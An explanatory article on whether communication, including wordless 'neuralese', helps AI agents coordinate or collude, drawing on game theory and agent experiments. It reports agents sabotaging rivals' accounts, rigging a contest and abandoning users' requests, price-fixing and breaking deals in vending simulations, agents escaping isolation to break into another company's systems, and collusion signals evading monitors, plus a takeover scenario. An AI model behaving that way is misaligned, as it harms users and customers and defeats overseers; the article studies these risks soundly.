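The word "neuralese" comes from Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein, researchers at Berkeley. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), they studied simple agents that had learned to cooperate by passing each other vectors, and tried to work out what the vectors meant. In one game, virtual cars had to cross a junction without crashing. Their signals meant roughly "Proceed" and "Done", according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is 'neuralese'?* (2026). The paper introduced the name tentatively, with the words "we might call", as Baronchelli points out.

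Later writers applied the term "neuralese" to thinking as well as to messages. Most reasoning models write down their intermediate steps in words and read them back before continuing. Developers adopted this practice, known as chain of thought, to get better answers. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) calls its safety benefit accidental, since it leaves notes that people and more trusted models can check. A model can instead feed its vectors back into itself, as Meta's Coconut project did in 2024 and as Zou's agents do between messages. In AI 2027, a fictional forecast that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a model gains "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets it think for longer without writing anything down. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) describes this as the point in the story where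 humans lose the ability to oversee AI.

A 2025 research agenda distinguished neuralese from reasoning that is still in text but hard to follow because the language has drifted, the text conceals a message, or the reasoning itself is alien. Microsoft's December 2026 report, as Baronchelli summarises it, uses the word more broadly, for any AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or unintelligible to them. A badly garbled note in English could count as neuralese under this definition, but not under the original one. There is plenty of evidence of agents compressing English until people struggle to understand it, but much less evidence of neuralese in the original sense.

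### Are agents in use already doing it?

The warning came on 8 December 2026 from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, a post calling for action to protect the public. *What is neuralese, the AI ‘language’ Microsoft is warning about?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, quotes the sentence that drew attention. Smith claimed that agents had unexpectedly begun to seek each other out to coordinate, and that they were beginning to communicate "in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese".

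Scribner notes that Smith did not specify which agents were doing this or how common it was. The Polish technology site Spider's Web searched the post for a named model, a link to a study or an incident of neuralese outside research, and found none (*Microsoft*, 2026). It also observes that the post had a political purpose, because Microsoft wants Congress to pass a federal AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Microsoft's lobbying does not mean it is wrong about the danger, but a factual claim of this kind needs at least one example.

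In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The incident supports Smith's first claim, but it isn't an example of wordless communication, because the agents wrote in words. Investigators pieced the events together from the agents' message boards and reasoning logs. The Dominican Republic Post says explicitly that the agents did not use neuralese.

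There is better evidence that single models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Smith's post also warned about. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong school student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The institute also saw Astra's written reasoning turn into oddly worded, abbreviated text with missing spaces, and thought this was probably a side effect of training and not an attempt to hide anything. Scribner also cites a report by The Information that some recent advances rely on techniques that reduce how much a model reveals of its thinking. None of this involves one agent passing vectors to another, and agents that reason without writing it down can still write to each other in English.

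If deployed agents start exchanging vectors, they will probably do so first inside a single company that runs many copies of one model on its own machines. Such a company can copy caches freely, needs no fusers, and would save a good deal of money if the fourfold gain in speed held up on larger models. It would not need to send the vectors through A2A or another public protocol, so outsiders might not find out unless the company told them.

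## Does being able to talk make AI agents coordinate better?

A message helps agents coordinate only if it changes what one of them does, whether the message is in words or vectors. Economists study when messages have this effect by using games simple enough to work out every outcome in advance, and AI researchers now use the same games to test agents.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without seeing what the other chooses. They can catch the stag only if both hunt it. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in a version that the game theorist Robert Aumann analysed in 1990.

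| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

Both hunters do best if they hunt the stag together, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone earns nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag. Hunting stag then earns 9*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if 9*p* > 7 + *p*, which means *p* > 7/8. A hunter who is 80% sure that the other will hunt stag should still hunt hare, for an average of 7.8 instead of 7.2.

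A message could raise *p*. Suppose a hunter is 60% sure that the other will hunt stag, and then hears the other promise to do so. If everyone who means to hunt stag makes this promise, and so do one in ten of those who mean to hunt hare, the chance rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%, which is enough to make the stag worth hunting. If half of the hare hunters make the promise, the chance rises only to 75%, which is too low. The stag is worth hunting after a promise as long as fewer than about 21% of hare hunters make one.

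Aumann objected that every player would promise to hunt stag, whatever they planned to do. A hare hunter earns 8 if the other player hunts stag and only 7 otherwise, so someone who plans to hunt hare also gains by promising stag. Since everyone makes the same promise, the chance stays at 60%. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to hunt stag therefore "conveys no information about what the players will do".

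The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. A hunter who expects the other to believe the promise does best by keeping it, because hunting stag together yields 9 and breaking the promise to hunt hare yields 8. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann is right to distrust the promise if the speaker has already chosen hare, but that making the promise before choosing can give the speaker a reason to hunt stag.

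### How much cheap talk can say

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed cheap talk when one side knows something and the other has to act on it. They showed that how much the messages can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests differ.

Suppose a supplier's agent knows how many cases of water a shop will sell next week, while the shop knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The shop wants to order exactly what it will sell, but the supplier would like it to order 10 more. The shop can't trust an exact figure, because the supplier's agent would gain by adding 10 to it. But a rough message can still be honest. Suppose the agent reports "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above, and the shop orders the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65.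 When demand is 30, the supplier would like an order of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. At any other level of demand, the honest message gets the supplier closer to the order it wants, so the agent has no reason to lie.

With a bias of *b* cases, the dividing line falls at 50 − 2*b*. If the supplier wants the shop to order 25 cases too many, the line reaches zero and nothing the agent says is useful. With no bias, the agent can just state the number.

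A richer language doesn't help here. With a bias of 10, only two messages are useful, whether they are sent in perfect English or as a vector with room for thousands of bits. The result assumes that the shop can't check the claim and that the two sides deal only once. A shop that kept records of past forecasts could do better.

### What people do

Charness tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona, paying them in pesetas at ten times Aumann's payoffs. One player in each pair marked on a form which move they intended to play, and then both players chose. Both hunted stag in 86% of rounds with the form and 17% without it. In a version with slightly milder payoffs, the player filling in the form had to choose a move first, and both hunted stag in only 38% of rounds, as Farrell would have predicted.

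The students weren't simply honest. Charness also had some of them play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but both players cooperated in 2 of 90 rounds.

Clark, Kay and Sefton found more support for Aumann in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* Their main game was a stag hunt with the same 7/8 threshold, but both players sent messages simultaneously. Talk raised the share of stag choices from 19% to 42%, although players announced stag 81% of the time. They also ran a version in which a hare hunter earns the same whatever the other player does, and so has nothing to gain from lying. When both players had promised stag, they kept the promise 96% of the time in that version and 50% of the time in the main game. Charness later ran the main game with a single written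 message, and both players chose stag 84% of the time, so how people exchange messages matters as well as the payoffs.

Past behaviour may be a better guide than promises when the promises are suspect. Duffy and Feltovich's *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared letting players send messages with letting them see what their partner did in the previous round. Seeing past actions worked better in games where talk should not be credible.

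*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), a meta-analysis of 45 results, provides the broadest human evidence. In a social dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by letting the others cooperate. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was larger in bigger groups.

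These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of cheap talk, which predicts that talking has no effect in a social dilemma. Many people evidently keep promises that cost them money, especially those made face to face. AI agents mostly write to each other, so the effect for written communication, 0.46, is the closer comparison, and they may not share people's reluctance to break promises.

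### Switching the channel on and off

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four language models play a stag hunt in which each earned 10 if all four hunted stag. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3. Groups of four different models never cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When each model could first broadcast a single word, the cooperation rate rose to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the rate was 52.2% without communication and 100% with the one-word broadcast.

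This is a striking gain from very little language, but the game made coordination easy. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the others do, so a hare hunter has no reason to lie, and Aumann's objection doesn't apply. The risk was also lower, because hunting stag has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare if the chance that all three others join in exceeds 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join.

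Madmoun and Lahlou then tried a harder game. Four agents could each put tokens into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and shared out equally, and the agents could pay to punish each other. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5, as other agents exploited and punished those that signalled good intentions. When the pot was multiplied by 4, an agent got back the whole token, which removed the conflict between its own interest and the group's. Talk then raised contributions to 100%, and payoffs rose slightly.

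Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, got a more encouraging result from a similar game with five agents, in which each token an agent contributed returned 0.32 tokens to that agent. They compared games with no messages, public messages only, private messages only, and both public and private messages.

| | No messages | With messages | Kind of message |
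|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 59% | 92% | Public |
| Average of six models | 59% | 70% | Private only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5% | 31.5% | Private only |

The figures are the share of turns on which an agent contributed anything, so giving one token out of twenty counted as cooperating. The gain was still real, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's average contribution rose from 10 tokens to 20 when messages were public. Public messages probably worked better because every agent saw the same promises and knew the others had seen them. In private, agents made side deals that nobody could enforce.

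Alibaba's Qwen Plus responded differently from the other models. It contributed on at most 62% of turns even with every communication channel open, and it broke a fifth of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that "speech coordinates the willing", but something other than speech usually got unwilling agents to cooperate. A manager with the power to punish raised cooperation by xAI's Grok 3 from 16% to 100%. Qwen also contributed more under a manager but kept lying about it. Even without a manager, four Claude agents that could talk kept a single Qwen agent cooperating.

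Delays in communication can also reduce cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) slowed the messages between agents playing a version of the prisoner's dilemma. As delays grew, agents began to exploit partners that were slow to respond, without being told to. Very long delays interrupted these cycles of exploitation, and cooperation partly recovered.

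### Sharing a lake

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents share a lake of fish for twelve months. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, and the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Starting from a full lake, the agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they take 15 tons each, the remaining 25 tons grow to only 50, which is less than the 75 they would need to catch the same amount the next month.

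The original GovSim experiments found communication critical to preserving the lake's fish stock, but most models still caused it to collapse, even with a discussion every month. *AgentCity* (2026) reports that the highest survival rate was below 54%. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the agents could not reason about the long-term consequences of fishing. One remedy in GovSim was to tell agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. When Curvo and colleagues repeated this test, small models failed without that information, while the largest models did well with or without it. The small models could already talk to each other, but none of them calculated the limit and shared it with the others.

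A model that can do the arithmetic may be able to help a weaker model manage the lake. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3, which managed the lake well, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that DeepSeek-V3 could lead GPT-4o-mini to behave similarly. They did not repeat the test without communication, so the finding about communication's effect still rests on the original study.

The problem persists in newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight of them in a commons based on GovSim. In one setting, the average time groups lasted ranged from 2.8 rounds for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 10.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

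*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared agents with people in a shared environment that the experimenters occasionally disrupted. Communication helped both groups, but it helped the agents more because the people already coordinated well without it. The agents still did worse than the people overall. People asked more questions, while agents spent more of their messages announcing what they were about to do.

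### Working as a team

In most of these games, an agent only has to choose a number or one of two moves. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, built a survival game called ALEM that is closer to real teamwork. Its agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks need two or more agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a short time.

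The researchers then took away the agents' tools one at a time. The scores below are for two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller, open Gemma 4 31B, at the hardest setting. Each score is a percentage of the maximum possible reward.

| What the agents lost | Gemini, joint tasks | Gemini, other tasks | Gemma, joint tasks | Gemma, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
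| Messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Most or all reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, both models lost more than half of their score on joint tasks, but their scores on other tasks changed little. This is the cleanest evidence that talking helps agents coordinate specifically, rather than improving their performance on all tasks. The content of the messages seems to have mattered too. Gemini's agents discussed timing in 35.7% of their messages, compared with 21.7% for Gemma's.

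Messages alone were far from enough, however. Gemma scored only 0.7 on joint tasks when the researchers gave it the rules of the basic game but not the rules and cues for coordination. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was second best at the other tasks but scored just 4.2 on the joint ones, behind some much smaller models. Six teams that mixed models all did worse on joint tasks than the same models did in single-model teams, by 3.3 points on average, though they did mostly better on the other tasks. The models in the mixed teams could all read each other's English. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may have differed in how they used messages and how far ahead they planned, but six teams in one game are too few to be sure.

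For comparison, three of the researchers played one session at the same setting and scored 18.9 on joint tasks. They stopped after 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

### Swarms of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with much larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

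The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about ten flaws per million tokens compared with three. But the separate agents had been told to search the main code, and roughly half of the group's flaws lay outside it. Within the main code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The agents in the group had also been free to choose where to search, build tools and specialise, so talk wasn't the only difference. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, which is a good reason to use both.

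Searching for flaws suits large groups of agents because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. To test work in which agents do depend on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, again with a forum and a shared code repository. Programmers who share code usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that somebody has to merge into the main version. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests. Going from 10 agents to 80 raises the number of pairs that might interfere with each other's work from 45 to 3,160.

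The models failed in different ways:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6**, the oldest, worked on the same files but clashed. Groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 requests, and most went nowhere.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files and hardly worked with the others.
- **Sonnet 5**, the newest, both shared files and merged its changes.

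All of these agents had the same forum, so the forum can't explain the difference between them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive didn't help much. Merging code is a measure of coordination, not of whether the result was worth making, and even the well-coordinated groups produced bad games, with baffling controls and no sense of what a human player would enjoy.

Dividing up work is harder when the agents are copies of each other. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a program that renders light, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents could have used the forum to choose different projects, which a group of people would probably have done without trying.

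### Could AIs coordinate far more cheaply than people?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, expects future AIs to be able to avoid most of these difficulties. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the owners still have managers and staff with their own aims. Two AIs might merge without that drawback by building a third AI that pursues both their goals.

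Merging is easiest to describe for AIs with utility functions, formulas that score every outcome by how much the AI values it. If two AIs have functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the merged AI could maximise *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where the weight *w* reflects what each side brought to the deal. In the stag hunt, a merged AI would make both players' choices and take the stag. Without merging, one AI might inspect the other's code and confirm that it will hunt stag. This would answer Aumann's objection, because a program that an agent can verify isn't cheap talk.

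In 2019, Dai extended the argument to AIs that let people correct them or shut them down. Such an AI might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and could lose out to AIs that cooperate more freely. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) then described a way for AIs to coordinate better that doesn't require them to have utility functions. The cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, which eventually stops companies from growing. A company staffed by copies of one AI, all loyal to the chief executive, would have no office politics and no need to monitor for slacking, so it could grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under a single AI.

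There are several reasons for doubt. Nobody has found a tidy utility function inside a language model, and its goals may be too entangled with everything else to extract. An AI could also show its partner code other than the code it really runs, so the partner would still have to trust it. Copying can make cheats harder to punish, since a program that breaks a deal can reappear elsewhere under another name. The two AIs also still have to agree on *w*, just as the haulage firms had to agree on how to divide their saving.

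Dai considers enforcement a bigger obstacle than bargaining, and gives the example of a country that would win a war against its neighbour nine times in ten. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die instead of fighting. But if the stronger country loses the roll, it can attack anyway, which raises its overall chance of winning to 99%. The neighbour therefore has no reason to agree to the roll unless something makes the result binding. AIs that could bind themselves to such agreements would have an advantage over governments.

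There is a deeper disagreement about why coordination is hard. Dai mostly blames differences in what people want. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* argues that the usual cause is missing information, as when sellers know that customers for their product exist but can't find them. Within each group, Anthropic's game builders ran on the same model and had the same instructions, which made them close to Dai's company of loyal copies, yet the older ones still couldn't combine their work. So even without conflicts of interest, it can be hard for agents to know what the others are doing. But Sonnet 5 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions, so these failures are weak evidence about the limits of later systems.

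### When is language the bottleneck?

Being able to talk helps agents coordinate when their goals are compatible and each needs information that only another has, such as which target to mine or which animal to hunt. A single word can be enough in these cases. Once agents have a channel, the difficulty is often in deciding what to say. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements: the format must be able to express the necessary information, the sender must pick out what matters, and the receiver must use it correctly.

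The first can fail even when agents report honestly. Suppose two valves are each equally likely to be open or shut, independently of each other, and an alarm sounds if exactly one is open. Two agents each see a different valve. Whatever an agent sees, it would put the chance of an alarm at 50%, so the agents learn nothing by exchanging only these estimates. If each also said whether its valve was open, they could work out whether the alarm would sound.

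Anthropic tested the other two requirements by giving four agents a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, although a single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. The agents could say anything to each other, but those in groups that chose wrong either didn't mention what only they knew or didn't press it when the others seemed to agree.

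When a speaker could gain by lying, lack of trust limits coordination, and more talk helps less than a record of past behaviour, a penalty for breaking promises, or a way to check claims. When goals conflict outright, talk can only help the agents find a compromise, and they may not look for one. In another test, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Every model tested began by sabotaging its rivals, locking their accounts and running scripts that killed their work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents left each other notes explaining their instructions.

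In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest and keep the winning version. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two conceded gracefully and abandoned what their own users had asked for.

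## Does being able to talk make AI agents collude?

Anthropic's three programming agents settled their dispute with a speed contest, but this left two of their users worse off. When sellers make a deal with each other, their customers pay for it. Economists have worked out the conditions under which such a deal can last, and these depend less on messages than one might expect.

### When a cartel holds together

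Suppose several agents sell identical bottled water, round after round, and customers always buy the cheapest. If all the agents charge the monopoly price, they make a combined profit of $100 a round. Any agent can take almost all of that by charging a cent less, but the others then cut their prices to cost for good, so it makes no profit in later rounds.

Let *δ* be how much an agent values a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. With *n* sellers, an agent that keeps the deal earns 100/*n* every round, which is worth (100/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …), or 100/(*n*(1 − *δ*)). An agent that cheats earns 100 once. Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers need a *δ* of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9, so large cartels need very patient members.

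Talk doesn't change this threshold, because a promise to keep the price up isn't binding, and undercutting by a cent is as tempting after the promise as before. But the threshold only determines whether a cartel can last, not how it starts. Any price between cost and the monopoly price can hold under the same condition, so the sellers have to settle on one, which they can do with a single message.

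Messages also help sellers collude when they can't see each other's prices. When an agent's sales fall, its partner may be cheating or demand may just be low, and a wrong guess can start a needless price war. Slow detection also makes cheating more profitable. If it takes *k* rounds to notice a cheat, the condition becomes *δ<sup>k</sup>* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, so two sellers that need two rounds must have a *δ* of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. Sharing sales records could shorten the delay, provided the records are honest.

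### High prices without a word

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) paired GPT-4 agents, with each agent setting the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating with the rival or mention that the rival was also an AI.

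For a product that costs $1 to make, the demand formula in the experiment implies a price of about $1.47 if the two firms compete and $1.92 if a monopolist owns both. The agents settled above the competitive price, by an amount that depended on a few words in their instructions. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned close to what a monopolist would, while agents reminded that a lower price sells more units charged less.

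The agents kept written notes between rounds, and some of the notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the games and replaced an agent's notes with one such warning. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A note about undercutting the rival lowered them by about the same amount. The agents also punished each other, but far more mildly than in the formula's permanent price war. With the instructions that led to higher prices, a ten-cent cut by a rival was associated with a cut of about one cent in the next round.

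These results date from GPT-4, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that they hold for GPT-5.2. Programs other than language models also behave this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces the research back to Calvano and colleagues, who found in 2020 that much simpler programs could learn to set high prices by trial and error. Agents can also divide a market between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several goods to sell.

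It is debatable whether any of this is collusion. Fish and colleagues use the word for any high prices that learning programs reach without human design, but competition law usually requires an agreement, and these agents never made one. Customers pay the higher price under either definition. A merchant could hand pricing to such an agent in good faith, because GPT-4, when asked, answered that it would not help anyone collude.

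### Adding a channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of messages by running the same simulated metals market with and without them. Five sellers valued each lot at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could name a price, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In one version, each seller could also send the other sellers a message every round. All the agents in this comparison used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and each version ran ten times.

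| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could message each other tried to coordinate more, asked for higher prices, and moved closer to each other's prices over time, but they earned less. Dividing their profit by their margin on each lot suggests that they made roughly 43 trades instead of 79, out of a possible 150, presumably because buyers refused to pay so much. By the same rough arithmetic, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410. The sellers' messages therefore seem to have hurt both sides, and the buyers more. However, there were only ten runs, and the uncertainty ranges for price and profit overlap. Buyers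 were also accepting more of these sellers' high prices towards the end, so the sellers might have benefited from a longer session.

Without messages, these sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds, unlike the silent pairs that Fish and colleagues studied. One plausible reason is that five sellers find it harder than two to reach an understanding through prices alone, so they gain more from being able to message each other. But the markets also differed in other ways. For example, buyers in the metals market could bargain.

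Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take a private channel between sellers as a hint to collude, even though the instructions didn't suggest colluding. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the hint together with the effect of being able to talk. In some runs, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep healthy margins, and the average price rose by almost $6. This pressure had a larger effect than either the hint or the channel. An overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them lowered prices in ordinary runs but made almost no difference when the sellers were under this pressure.

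Newer models have also colluded in Vending-Bench, a simulation run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs in which agents manage vending machines. Futurism describes a competitive mode in which the machines share a location and price wars break out. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

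The models' willingness to collude has varied from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the later Opus 4.8 as turning down a deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The company thought the model feared punishment more than it objected to price-fixing. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one of three competitors to start price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

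In a July 2026 test, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They could email each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Once they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 won after breaking 11 agreements, far more than its rivals (Retail Systems, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026).

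Sol's one-cent undercut is the textbook way to cheat a cartel. Email made it easy for the agents to reach agreements but didn't make them keep them. The undercut barely helped customers at that point, since $2.14 was still 43% above the wholesale price. Andon Labs' agents could always talk to each other, so their behaviour doesn't show how much of the price-fixing depended on email.

### Plotting inside a team

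Sellers have an obvious reason to collude, but *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for collusion in teams whose members are all supposed to work towards one goal. In one environment, agents acting for software engineers divide up tasks, and each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. The team scores well if it completes many important tasks at low cost and no two agents claim the same one. In the other environments, agents schedule meetings or run hospital departments that share supplies.

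These environments score every possible combination of choices, so the researchers can calculate how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They call this shortfall the agent's regret. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. For example, if two plotters fall 1 and 3 points short of their best and the rest of the team falls 6 points short on average, the plotters' advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. Another model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and rates them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

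With both measures, the researchers can distinguish agents that plot but don't act on it from agents that gain at the team's expense without writing anything suspicious.

The main experiment covered 19 models. All the agents first worked through one public channel. The researchers then repeated the same problems with an extra private channel between two agents picked at random. They described this channel neutrally and did not tell the pair to collude. The suspicion rating rose by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel brought no reliable gain. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but about half of the 19 would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect.

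The increase in suspicious talk may also be less worrying than it sounds. In one private message reproduced by the researchers, an agent claims a job and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, as a considerate colleague would. The simplest rating scale gives two points to coordination "that could be normal cooperation", so an average rise of half a point could include a lot of ordinary teamwork.

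Nakamura and colleagues also told pairs to maximise their own joint reward. With this instruction, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, and 15 had a suspicion rating at least one point higher than in the public-only games. Yet the models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain more. The researchers call plotting without the matching actions "collusion on paper". Their results are averages for each model, so they don't show what share of individual plots the agents carried out. In a follow-up, colluding agents running on Kimi K2 left better options untaken even when they chose before everyone else, which suggests that the rest of the team was not what made their plots fail.

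Some evidence suggests that the danger is real for some models. GPT-4.1-mini had a large advantage in the main experiment, and in 50 reruns the private channel raised its advantage by 2.18 points. The researchers picked this model for the reruns because its first result stood out, so they treat the finding as exploratory. Larger models tended to gain less from an unprompted private channel than smaller ones.

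A coalition's success also depended on what its members controlled. In the hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while those made up only of departments often failed. When a second model monitored the private channel and reported any plotting on the public one, the advantage of pairs instructed to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But agents may signal to each other in messages that look harmless to a monitor, so a clean transcript doesn't prove that they aren't colluding.

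### Would separation stop more capable systems?

An AI agent that breaks 11 agreements, or one that plots but overlooks the best move, may be a poor guide to how a system that reasons better than people would behave. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. Setting such AIs against each other would then stop working, even if people kept them apart. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't take part.

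This could replace messages. Suppose, for example, that two AIs each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. Each can study the other's code, and cooperates only if it predicts that the other will. If the predictions are right with probability *q*, an AI that cooperates earns 3*q* on average, and one that doesn't earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating earns more if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The AIs exchange no messages, and the cartel condition no longer applies because they don't need later rounds to punish cheating.

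In Yudkowsky's example, one AI checks another's designs for tiny machines. The checker's secret goal is to make paperclips, and the designer's is to make staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, if the checker can verify the commitment. Or it could hide in the design a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between them. The second plan depends less on exotic reasoning, but it needs a channel between the AIs, which in this case is the design that people asked one to pass to the other.

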